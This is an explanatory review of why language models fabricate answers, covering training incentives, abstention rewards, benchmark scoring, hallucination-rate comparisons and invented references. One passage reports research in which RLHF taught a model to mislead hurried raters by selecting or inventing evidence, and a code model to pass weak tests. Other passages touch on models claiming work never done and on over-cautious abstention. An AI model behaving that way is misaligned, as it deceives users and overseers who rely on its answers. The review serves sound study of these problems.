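The word "know" has several meanings in the titles of these papers. In the weakest sense, a network knows that it is guessing if someone else can predict the error from its activity or its repeated answers, and the AUROCs show that this is often possible. In a stronger sense, the network itself uses the signal, as it does in the refusal circuit. A third sense requires the network to be able to report the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know" a given person, film, city or song, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing its known-name features shifted the answer only slightly.

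It is also unclear how much of the signal is about the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a predictor trained on trivia might learn which questions are hard for everyone. They compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. That suggests some self-knowledge, but the effect was small. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that the hidden states of one model can reveal hallucinations written by another, with an AUROC of at least 0.770 even on summaries, the hardest task. In that case the signal can't be about the reading model's own memory, so part of what these detectors pick up must be in the text.

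None of this is lying by the standard definition. In the Karpathy example, the features that normally accompany a known answer were active, and there is no sign that the model was withholding a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues also treat confabulation and lying in pursuit of a reward as separate mechanisms. It is harder to excuse a model that claims to have done work it never did, because the conversation record may contradict the claim.

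Some errors are closer to bluffing. Ferrando and colleagues examined questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered instead of declining. Before the model began its reply, one feature tended to be more active for wrong answers than for right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. It is also active on text about things nobody has established or disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. A developer could in principle train the model to decline when this feature is strongly active, though the model would then also decline some questions it would have answered correctly. Its existing training had not taught it to do this reliably.

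## Why did training on human examples and ratings not stop fabrication?

Base models already contain signals that partly separate a guess from a memory, so post-training might have taught ChatGPT to say "I don't know" when it was guessing. In the launch post, OpenAI gave three reasons why this was difficult:

- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.
- A model trained to be more cautious also declines questions it could answer correctly.
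- Human examples mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the example reflects what the person knows.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Suppose a contractor writing example answers is asked for Edith Marlow's birth month, finds it in a parish register, and writes "She was born in March". The answer is true, but the model's weights hold almost no information about Marlow to recall, so the example can instead teach the model to answer such questions by confidently naming a month.

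Alignment researchers had described this flaw in behaviour cloning by 2021. The contractor's answer depends on hidden information, h, which the model lacks. To imitate her as closely as possible, the model has to average over everything h might be:

P(answer) = Σₕ P(answer | h) P(h)

Sampling from this average amounts to guessing what is in the register and answering as confidently as someone who has read it. Developers get no warning when this happens. Conversely, if the contractor writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered correctly, the model learns to withhold the answer.

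John Schulman applied this argument to ChatGPT in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reported his example, a training question that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and is paired with the correct answer, "Solo". This example teaches the model to use what it has stored if it learned about the film in pretraining, but to guess if it didn't. Schulman expected the same problem in small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has stored more facts than they have.

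Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an example whose answer it doesn't know can memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but not much use, or generalise from the example and learn to make up answers. Some readers objected that if training adjusts all the weights, the model might learn the new fact, as it does in pretraining.

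### Teaching a model new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out which facts the model already had, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, generated 17 answers per prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then trained the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

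The model did learn the unknown facts, but much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. With longer training, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line as the model learned more of them:

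accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown examples. In the worst case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts for 50 passes. Its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before training fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% at the end, even though every training answer was correct. The model also got worse at kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

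So Goldberg's readers were right that a model can learn new facts this way, but learning them makes it less accurate on old ones. The experiment used only one model and short answers, and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early, though they may have reasons to continue. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on the contractors' examples for 16 passes because longer training improved its human ratings, even though its predictions on held-out examples got worse after the first pass. The contractors' examples covered many tasks besides factual questions, so this doesn't show that the extra passes caused fabrication.

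Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model learns from a training example when it doesn't know the relevant fact. They proposed that it learns a blind guess, the response that best fits all the unfamiliar examples taken together. To test this, they trained Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, with the answers to the unfamiliar ones split evenly between B and C. On new questions, the more unfamiliar the subject, the closer the model came to splitting its own answers evenly between B and C, whatever the right answer was. On familiar subjects, it still favoured the right answer.

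The same tendency can make a model more honest. When Kang and colleagues trained a model to answer unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", it gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model, trained on just as many "I don't know" answers but with the questions chosen regardless of familiarity, abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The examples therefore have to match the gaps in a particular model's knowledge, which a contractor cannot see.

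### Ratings from people who can't check

In RLHF the model writes its own answers, so in theory it can learn which ones to avoid. Goldberg expected a model to stop inventing answers because invented ones would score badly in the long run. But they score badly only if raters notice the inventions. Schulman said in his lecture that RLHF relied on human approval, "what's convincing, what sounds right".

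Checking facts is slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues cite a project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one short biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Schulman said on the podcast Talk RL that a rater might spend half an hour comparing two answers, but training would use only one bit of information from the comparison, which answer was better. He and his colleagues had also asked raters to score factual accuracy and coherence separately, but using those scores hardly helped. He worried less about random mistakes than about consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which OpenAI's launch post also mentions. This preference matters for fabrication because longer answers usually make more claims, and guessing adds length just as stating facts does.

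A ranking also doesn't say how wrong an answer is. The reward model gives each answer a score r and learns from pairs by the rule

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The training data records a rater's preference in the same form whether the rejected answer gave a wrong publication date or recommended a lethal dose. The reward model can learn something about how much worse one answer is from how consistently raters agree, but they will agree most about faults that are easy to see. Schulman thought that without a better measure, a model could not learn exactly when to answer and when to express doubt.

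Post-training did reduce fabrication on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. One of Goldberg's readers saw the InstructGPT results as evidence against Schulman, because the models trained only on human examples made up less than both the base models and the models after RLHF. Another reader replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model. But Schulman's argument doesn't apply to closed-domain tasks. The contractor and the model work from the same text, so the contractor knows nothing relevant that the model can't use, and a rater can check the answer against the text. On *TruthfulQA*, where the model has to answer from memory, the gains were small, and the smallest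 InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Raters can misjudge answers even with the source in front of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. After RLHF with a reward model trained on public chatbot ratings, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. With a reward model built for this task, acceptance of such wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

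Judging by the raters' comments, the model had learned to defend wrong answers by selecting evidence or making it up, so in this experiment RLHF taught it to fabricate. Something similar happened when a model was trained to write programs, although there the researchers simulated the raters during training by rewarding any program that passed two simple tests. The model produced more wrong programs that passed the tests people wrote, and its code became harder to read. The models were small and the raters were in a hurry, so the effect may be a different size in commercial chatbots. But many commercial raters also work under time pressure, often on subjects they don't know.

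### The cost of caution

Telling raters to reward doubt can make a model hedge too much. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, and they suspect it is partly why the model sometimes said a simple question had no single answer, even when it clearly had one.

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, because the model declined some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

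Schulman proposed using human examples to show the model how to express uncertainty, question a false premise and admit a mistake, and then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. The examples have to come first because, as Goldberg notes, reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it.

How cautious the model becomes depends on the rewards. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one w and an abstention s, a model that wants the highest average reward should answer only when its chance p of being right satisfies

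p > (s − w) ÷ (a − w)

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Any chance of being right therefore made guessing better than abstaining, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When they changed the score for abstaining to 0, guessing was better only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right, and it mostly abstained on unfamiliar questions.

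### Paying the model to abstain

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested this on a larger scale. They gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
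|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Imitating, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that also distinguishes abstaining from errors | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Imitating correct answers made the model stop abstaining and give far more wrong answers, which is consistent with Schulman's argument. Rewarding only correct answers gave the highest accuracy, but the model also made more errors than the original. A reward that distinguished abstaining from errors cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, compared with 12 points when the model was taught to abstain by imitation.

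The algorithm generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group is either wrong or an abstention, and both score −1, the model learns nothing. If abstaining scores 0 instead, the model learns to abstain more often. In a group that also contains correct answers, abstaining can score below average, so the model learns to keep answering.

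A fixed reward for abstaining can still make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups with only errors and abstentions dominate what a model learns about abstaining, and that early in training they can make it abstain so often that it never recovers. Wei and colleagues' models avoided this, so the risk probably depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the question. It is roughly 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right, so it is high for questions the model nearly always gets wrong and low for those it usually gets right. The method also lowers this reward if the model begins to abstain too much.

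*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for declining to answer directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. No reward size is best for every purpose, and the developer of a medical chatbot might reasonably choose a higher one than the developer of a quiz game.

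These methods supply the missing source of truth only for questions with known answers, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot to write.

### Checking the claims in long answers

For longer text, Tian and colleagues replaced the human rater with an automatic fact-checker. They had a model write several biographies of the same person, split each into separate claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. In every pair of biographies, they marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred, then trained the model on these preferences. They did the same for questions about medical conditions.

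The researchers started from the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and compared the result with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Llama 2 Chat made an average of 21.4 correct and 6.3 wrong claims per biography, while the new model made 19.3 correct and 2.8 wrong. The share of claims that were wrong was 22.6% for Llama 2 Chat and 12.0% for the new model in biographies, and 38.1% and 19.1% in medical answers. When the researchers applied the method to Llama 2 Chat, wrong claims fell by less, from 6.3 to 4.4 per biography and from 6.7 to 6.2 per medical answer. The results may also overstate the improvement, because the same kind of fact-checker provided both the training signal and the grades.

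Tian and colleagues also tried a version that judged each claim by a model's own confidence in it instead of by Wikipedia. Starting from the base model, this version reduced wrong claims to 3.5 per biography, but it also reduced correct claims, to 11.7, so the share of claims that were correct was hardly better than Llama 2 Chat's. It worked better on medical questions.

Kang and colleagues found that a reward model's errors can encourage fabrication. A reward model trained on true statements it could not verify tends to give high scores to any unfamiliar claim. They therefore trained a more cautious reward model on answers written by the same base model, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so it learned to give such claims low scores. The share of true claims in plot summaries was 45% after imitation alone, 54% with an ordinary reward model and 80% with the cautious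 one. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the model trained by imitation described a small yellow dog and his owner. The model trained with the cautious reward model described short films with puppets, which is less detailed but much closer to the truth.

### Did training for reasoning help?

Reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this affects models' responses to questions that have no answer. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The researchers deleted the statement that the list starts at 1, which made the problem unsolvable. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered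 37.

After such training, none of the four models tested declined more than 16% of the questions in any of three sets of unanswerable questions, even though every prompt told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones raised the share of unanswerable questions that Llama 3.1 8B declined from at most 1% to between 70% and 79%. The smallest model hardly improved on the mathematical sets. The change usually lowered accuracy on ordinary mathematics by a few points, and by up to ten on one competition set.

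This training even carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Marlow's birth month, however, has an answer that the model lacks. Shi and colleagues gave no reward for either a wrong answer or an abstention on answerable problems, so the training still gave the model no incentive to abstain when it lacked the answer.

Comparisons of finished reasoning models disagree on whether they hallucinate more than other models. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with counterparts that had not had large-scale reasoning training, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on three tests. It traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning, and suggested that these came from rewarding only the final answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes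 that DeepSeek reported better factual accuracy for R1, while OpenAI reported more hallucination in its o3 model. Its own tests suggest that the order of training matters. Models that first imitated examples of reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less, while models that had only one of these stages hallucinated more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey published in January 2026, still described the question as debated.

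Part of the disagreement may come from what each test counts. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2 points, because the model stopped abstaining. The model would therefore look better on a test of accuracy but worse on a test of hallucination.

*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) followed one family of chemistry models through each stage of training. The original model invented 34.7% of the claims in its reasoning. Imitation reduced this to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left it at 22.6%. When the reward also checked the claims in the reasoning, the rate fell to 4.3%, and not because the model wrote less. This method suits chemistry because many claims about a molecule follow from its structure, whereas a claim about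 Edith Marlow has to be checked against a document.

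## Do tests reward guessing, and how often do current models guess wrongly?

Most public tests report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, so developers who reward a model for answering "I don't know" risk lowering its place in the rankings. Kalai and colleagues think this way of scoring is the main reason fabrication survives post-training. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, they got the most accurate model in their experiment, and it never abstained.

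Their argument starts from the usual scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test asks for Edith Marlow's birth month, and the model gives "June" a probability of 9%. Guessing "June" scores 0.09 points on average, while saying "I don't know" scores zero. More generally, any answer with some chance of being right has an average score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however doubtful the model is. Search doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

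Kalai and colleagues then examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine graded each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. These included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software repair passes its tests. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, but it may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers.

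Adding a separate test for hallucination may not be enough, because a model that stops guessing loses points on every test with right-or-wrong grading. A separate test works for a habit such as opening every reply with "Certainly", because a model can drop that habit without losing points on other tests.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues took them from the system card for GPT-5:

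| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed at every question it declined and got one in ten of them right, its accuracy would have risen to about 27% and its error rate to about 73%. It would then have ranked first on accuracy while being almost as unreliable as o4-mini. In the actual results, subtracting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

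### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, so answering pays only above the target. A model that is 60% confident would face these choices:

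| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score at any confidence above 67%.

Several Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state a confidence target. They want this in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, since few developers pay attention to specialised hallucination tests.

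Stating the target matters because otherwise the choice of penalty largely decides which model scores best. A model that guesses often will beat a more cautious one when the penalty for errors is small, and lose to it when the penalty is large. A model that is told the target does best, at any level, by declining to answer whenever its chance of being right is below that target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several targets, without asking the model for a percentage.

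### Would better scoring change the models?

Users dislike refusals too. A chatbot that declines half of all questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, may lose its users to one that answers. Most of them will never find out how many of those answers were wrong. Confidence targets can allow for this, because t can be lower where refusals do more harm than errors. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the application and its users. They also admit that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because it doesn't account for how serious an error is or for other ways to show doubt, such as omitting a shaky detail or asking the user a question.

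A more practical difficulty is that the model needs a usable estimate of p. GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 answers wrong out of the 123 for which it had rated its confidence at 90 or higher. With a target of 0.9, it would have lost a net 87 points on those 123 answers while apparently following the instructions, whereas declining them all would have scored zero. Kalai and colleagues do not claim that existing models can follow such targets, but a test that penalises overconfidence at least exposes this problem, unlike one that measures only accuracy.

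The weakest part of the argument is the link from tests to training. A benchmark measures a finished model, and developers choose their own training rewards. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers build models to do well on the main benchmarks. This is plausible, but they report no experiment showing that different benchmarks would produce different models. Their own example is partly evidence against them, because OpenAI cut the error rate from 75% to 26% while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Right-or-wrong grading evidently does not prevent a developer from training a more cautious model, though anyone who looks only at accuracy will miss the improvement.

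### Who has adopted it?

Two months after Kalai and colleagues published their paper, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues as a reason for the penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer earns 0. The benchmark reports the average on a scale from −100 to 100. This scoring corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, although *AA-Omniscience* says only that the model is instructed to answer if it is confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

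The company then made the test part of its main ranking. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index added AA-Omniscience and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine right-or-wrong tests in the 2025 survey. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* still lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in version 5.0.1. The company has also changed the grading of a legal benchmark so that work containing a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

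Anthropic uses similar scoring in its own reports. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual tests without web access. Anthropic graded each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and its key measure was correct answers minus incorrect ones.

Most of these changes add a new test or measure, which is only part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. They also wanted developers to regrade the established tests and state the confidence target.

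### How often current models are wrong

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications. Models must answer them without tools. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so the grader counts "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on leading models and kept the set difficult, so the error rates don't show how often models get everyday questions wrong.

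The table combines their results with later versions of the company's leaderboard. Where the company gives only accuracy and the net score, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score. The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get fully right. The derived figures may be a few points off because they come from rounded numbers.

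| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
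| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) announced the test, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and only slightly, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

The leading models have improved much since then, mainly because they have learned more facts. Claude Fable 5.2 gets more than twice as many questions right as Claude 4.1 Opus did, but it declines or partly answers far fewer. When it lacks the full answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the first version, so easier questions cannot explain Claude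 Fable 5.2's higher score. Models also do about equally well on the published and secret questions, so there is little sign that they have memorised the published answers.

Some of the answers counted in the Claude Fable models' scores may come from a weaker model. Anthropic screens prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models before they reach the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a prompt to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, a weaker model answers it or the user gets a refusal. The leaderboard marks the later Fable models as having a fallback too.

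GPT-6 Astra reached a similar score by answering more cautiously. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave it 44 on the first version of the test, one point above Claude Fable 5.1. It was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which got 65% right. So it answered at most 65% of the questions correctly and at most 21% wrongly, and it declined or partly answered at least 14%. Among the spring models, *AA-Omniscience* gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 33 points, well ahead of GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the leaderboard.

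Google's newer Gemini 4 models are more cautious still. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4% on the current version. Artificial Analysis' summary of the results does not give the model's accuracy, but its net score is at most 64, the score of the third-placed entry, so it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. It got between 1% and 4% wrong and declined or partly answered at least about a third.

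Whether Gemini 4 Carbon did better than Claude Fable 5.2 depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a confidence target of 0.9, each error loses nine points, and Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall to about −29. Gemini 4 Carbon's score would stay above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude Fable 5.2, which might have declined to answer more often if it had been told to answer only when 90% confident.

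A newer model can also be less cautious than its predecessor. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without outside sources. It gives more correct answers, but incorrect answers increased slightly more, so its net score is slightly lower. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement. Anthropic was already reporting net scores by then, but this did not guarantee that its newer model would be more cautious.

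### Why hallucination rates with different denominators can't be compared

In the table, wrong answers fell from 49% of all questions for GPT-5 to 37% for GPT-5.5, but the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%. Both can happen because the hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right. GPT-5.5 got many more questions right than GPT-5, but it gave a wrong answer to a larger share of the rest.

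Other tests divide by something else. For SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all questions. A third possibility is to count only the questions a model tried to answer, which tells a reader how far to trust an answer once it appears. The same results look very different under each definition:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini, SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
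|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% | 12% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 76% | 54% | 12–13% |
| Questions it did not get fully right | 99% | 33% | 57% |

The last row is misleading on its own because it makes gpt-5-thinking-mini look more reliable than Claude Fable 5.2. The two models also took different tests, so the first row can't be used to rank them either.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on the first version of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. It declined or gave a partly correct answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, came first in both accuracy and net score but only 15th when Artificial Analysis ranked models by how rarely they hallucinate, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Readers therefore need to see the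 shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses another denominator, the number of responses. It counts any response with a factual error as a hallucination, which makes long answers look worse. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a response with 30 claims would have a 26% chance of containing at least one error. The measure also doesn't include an abstention rate, so readers can't tell whether a model made fewer errors because it got more facts right or because it made fewer claims.

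OpenAI ran this test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. It warns that the error rates are far higher than in ordinary use because these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination. The selection may also favour the newer model. If some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test includes questions chosen because that model failed them, and a different model of equal ability would probably do better on those questions. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happened. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who pointed out that the card does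 not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, including the one for hallucination.

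## Why do invented references look real, and how common are they?

Researchers can count invented references more easily than most other fabrications because anyone can check whether a paper with a given title exists. So there is good evidence on how often models invent references and how many of these references people have published.

### How a false reference comes together

A reference has a fixed form: authors, title, journal, year and usually an identifier. The most common identifier is the DOI, a code that leads to the paper's page online.

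For example, a user might ask a model without web access for a paper on how mosses survive drought. The model writes the reference one token at a time, like any other text. The author is likely to be a botanist who has published a lot about mosses, and once that name is in the context, a botanical journal is likely too. The title combines words that are common in titles on the subject. The DOI begins with "10." and a number assigned to the publisher, which often appears with that journal in the training text, so only the last few characters are a guess.

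Each part can be the most probable one and the whole can still be false. Suppose the model half remembers a real paper and gets the parts right with these probabilities:

| Part | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| First author | 0.9 |
| Journal | 0.8 |
| Year | 0.7 |
| Title | 0.6 |
| Identifier | 0.3 |

If the errors are independent, all five parts will be right about 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3) and all five will be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. So nearly every false reference contains at least one correct part, and a reader who recognises the author and the journal may take them as evidence that the rest is correct.

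In practice, the errors tend to cluster in the same references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the full references of 931 real papers. When the author or year was wrong, the journal and DOI were usually wrong too, often because the model had described a different paper. This clustering leaves more references with no errors. If errors in the nine fields they checked were independent, multiplying the fields' average accuracies would give about 18% of references completely right, but 50.9% were. In the constructed example, clustering could raise the chance of a completely right reference from 9% to at most 30%, which is the chance that the identifier is right.

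The names in false references also suggest that models produce what is probable. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined references to nonexistent works in scientific papers. Many of the authors named in them do not seem to exist, but those who could be linked to real researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. A famous name appears more often in the training text, so it is a more probable continuation.

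Invented references don't imitate real ones perfectly. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, trained a program to recognise false references from their text alone. It reached an average AUROC of 0.834 on references from models it had not seen in training. One clue was "et al.", which appeared in 22% of the real references and 5% of the false ones. A program can detect such a difference across thousands of references, but a reader can infer little from it about any single one.

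### Twenty-six models without web access

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers and removed one reference from each. They then asked 26 models to supply the missing reference in full, with either a DOI or a number from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The models came from eight developers, had release dates between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. The researchers looked for every title in four indexes and checked possible matches by hand. They classified 24,518 responses:

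| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| A real paper, with an identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| A real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| A paper that none of the indexes contains | 55.4% |
| The model declined | 1.7% |

Only 14.9% of the responses were right in every part. The five models from 2026 did better, with 35.3% fabricated and 31.8% completely right.

The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The average of 55.4% therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Several were small or old, so the average doesn't describe what a typical user would see in 2026.

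The test may also have been harder than an ordinary request. In 50 of the 69 passages, the researchers had removed an invented reference that they had found in an earlier audit of published papers, so for some of those passages there may be no paper that fits. But the researchers accepted any real paper, whether or not it supported the passage.

The models were making up new references and hardly ever copied false ones that had already appeared in print. On a scale from 0 to 1, the titles they invented had an average similarity of 0.34 to the false titles in print, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched.

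The results fit Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models may lack the capacity to store the titles of so many papers. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest always named the fewest real papers with working identifiers. The share was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Models of different sizes can also differ in their training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

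### The right first author and the wrong colleagues

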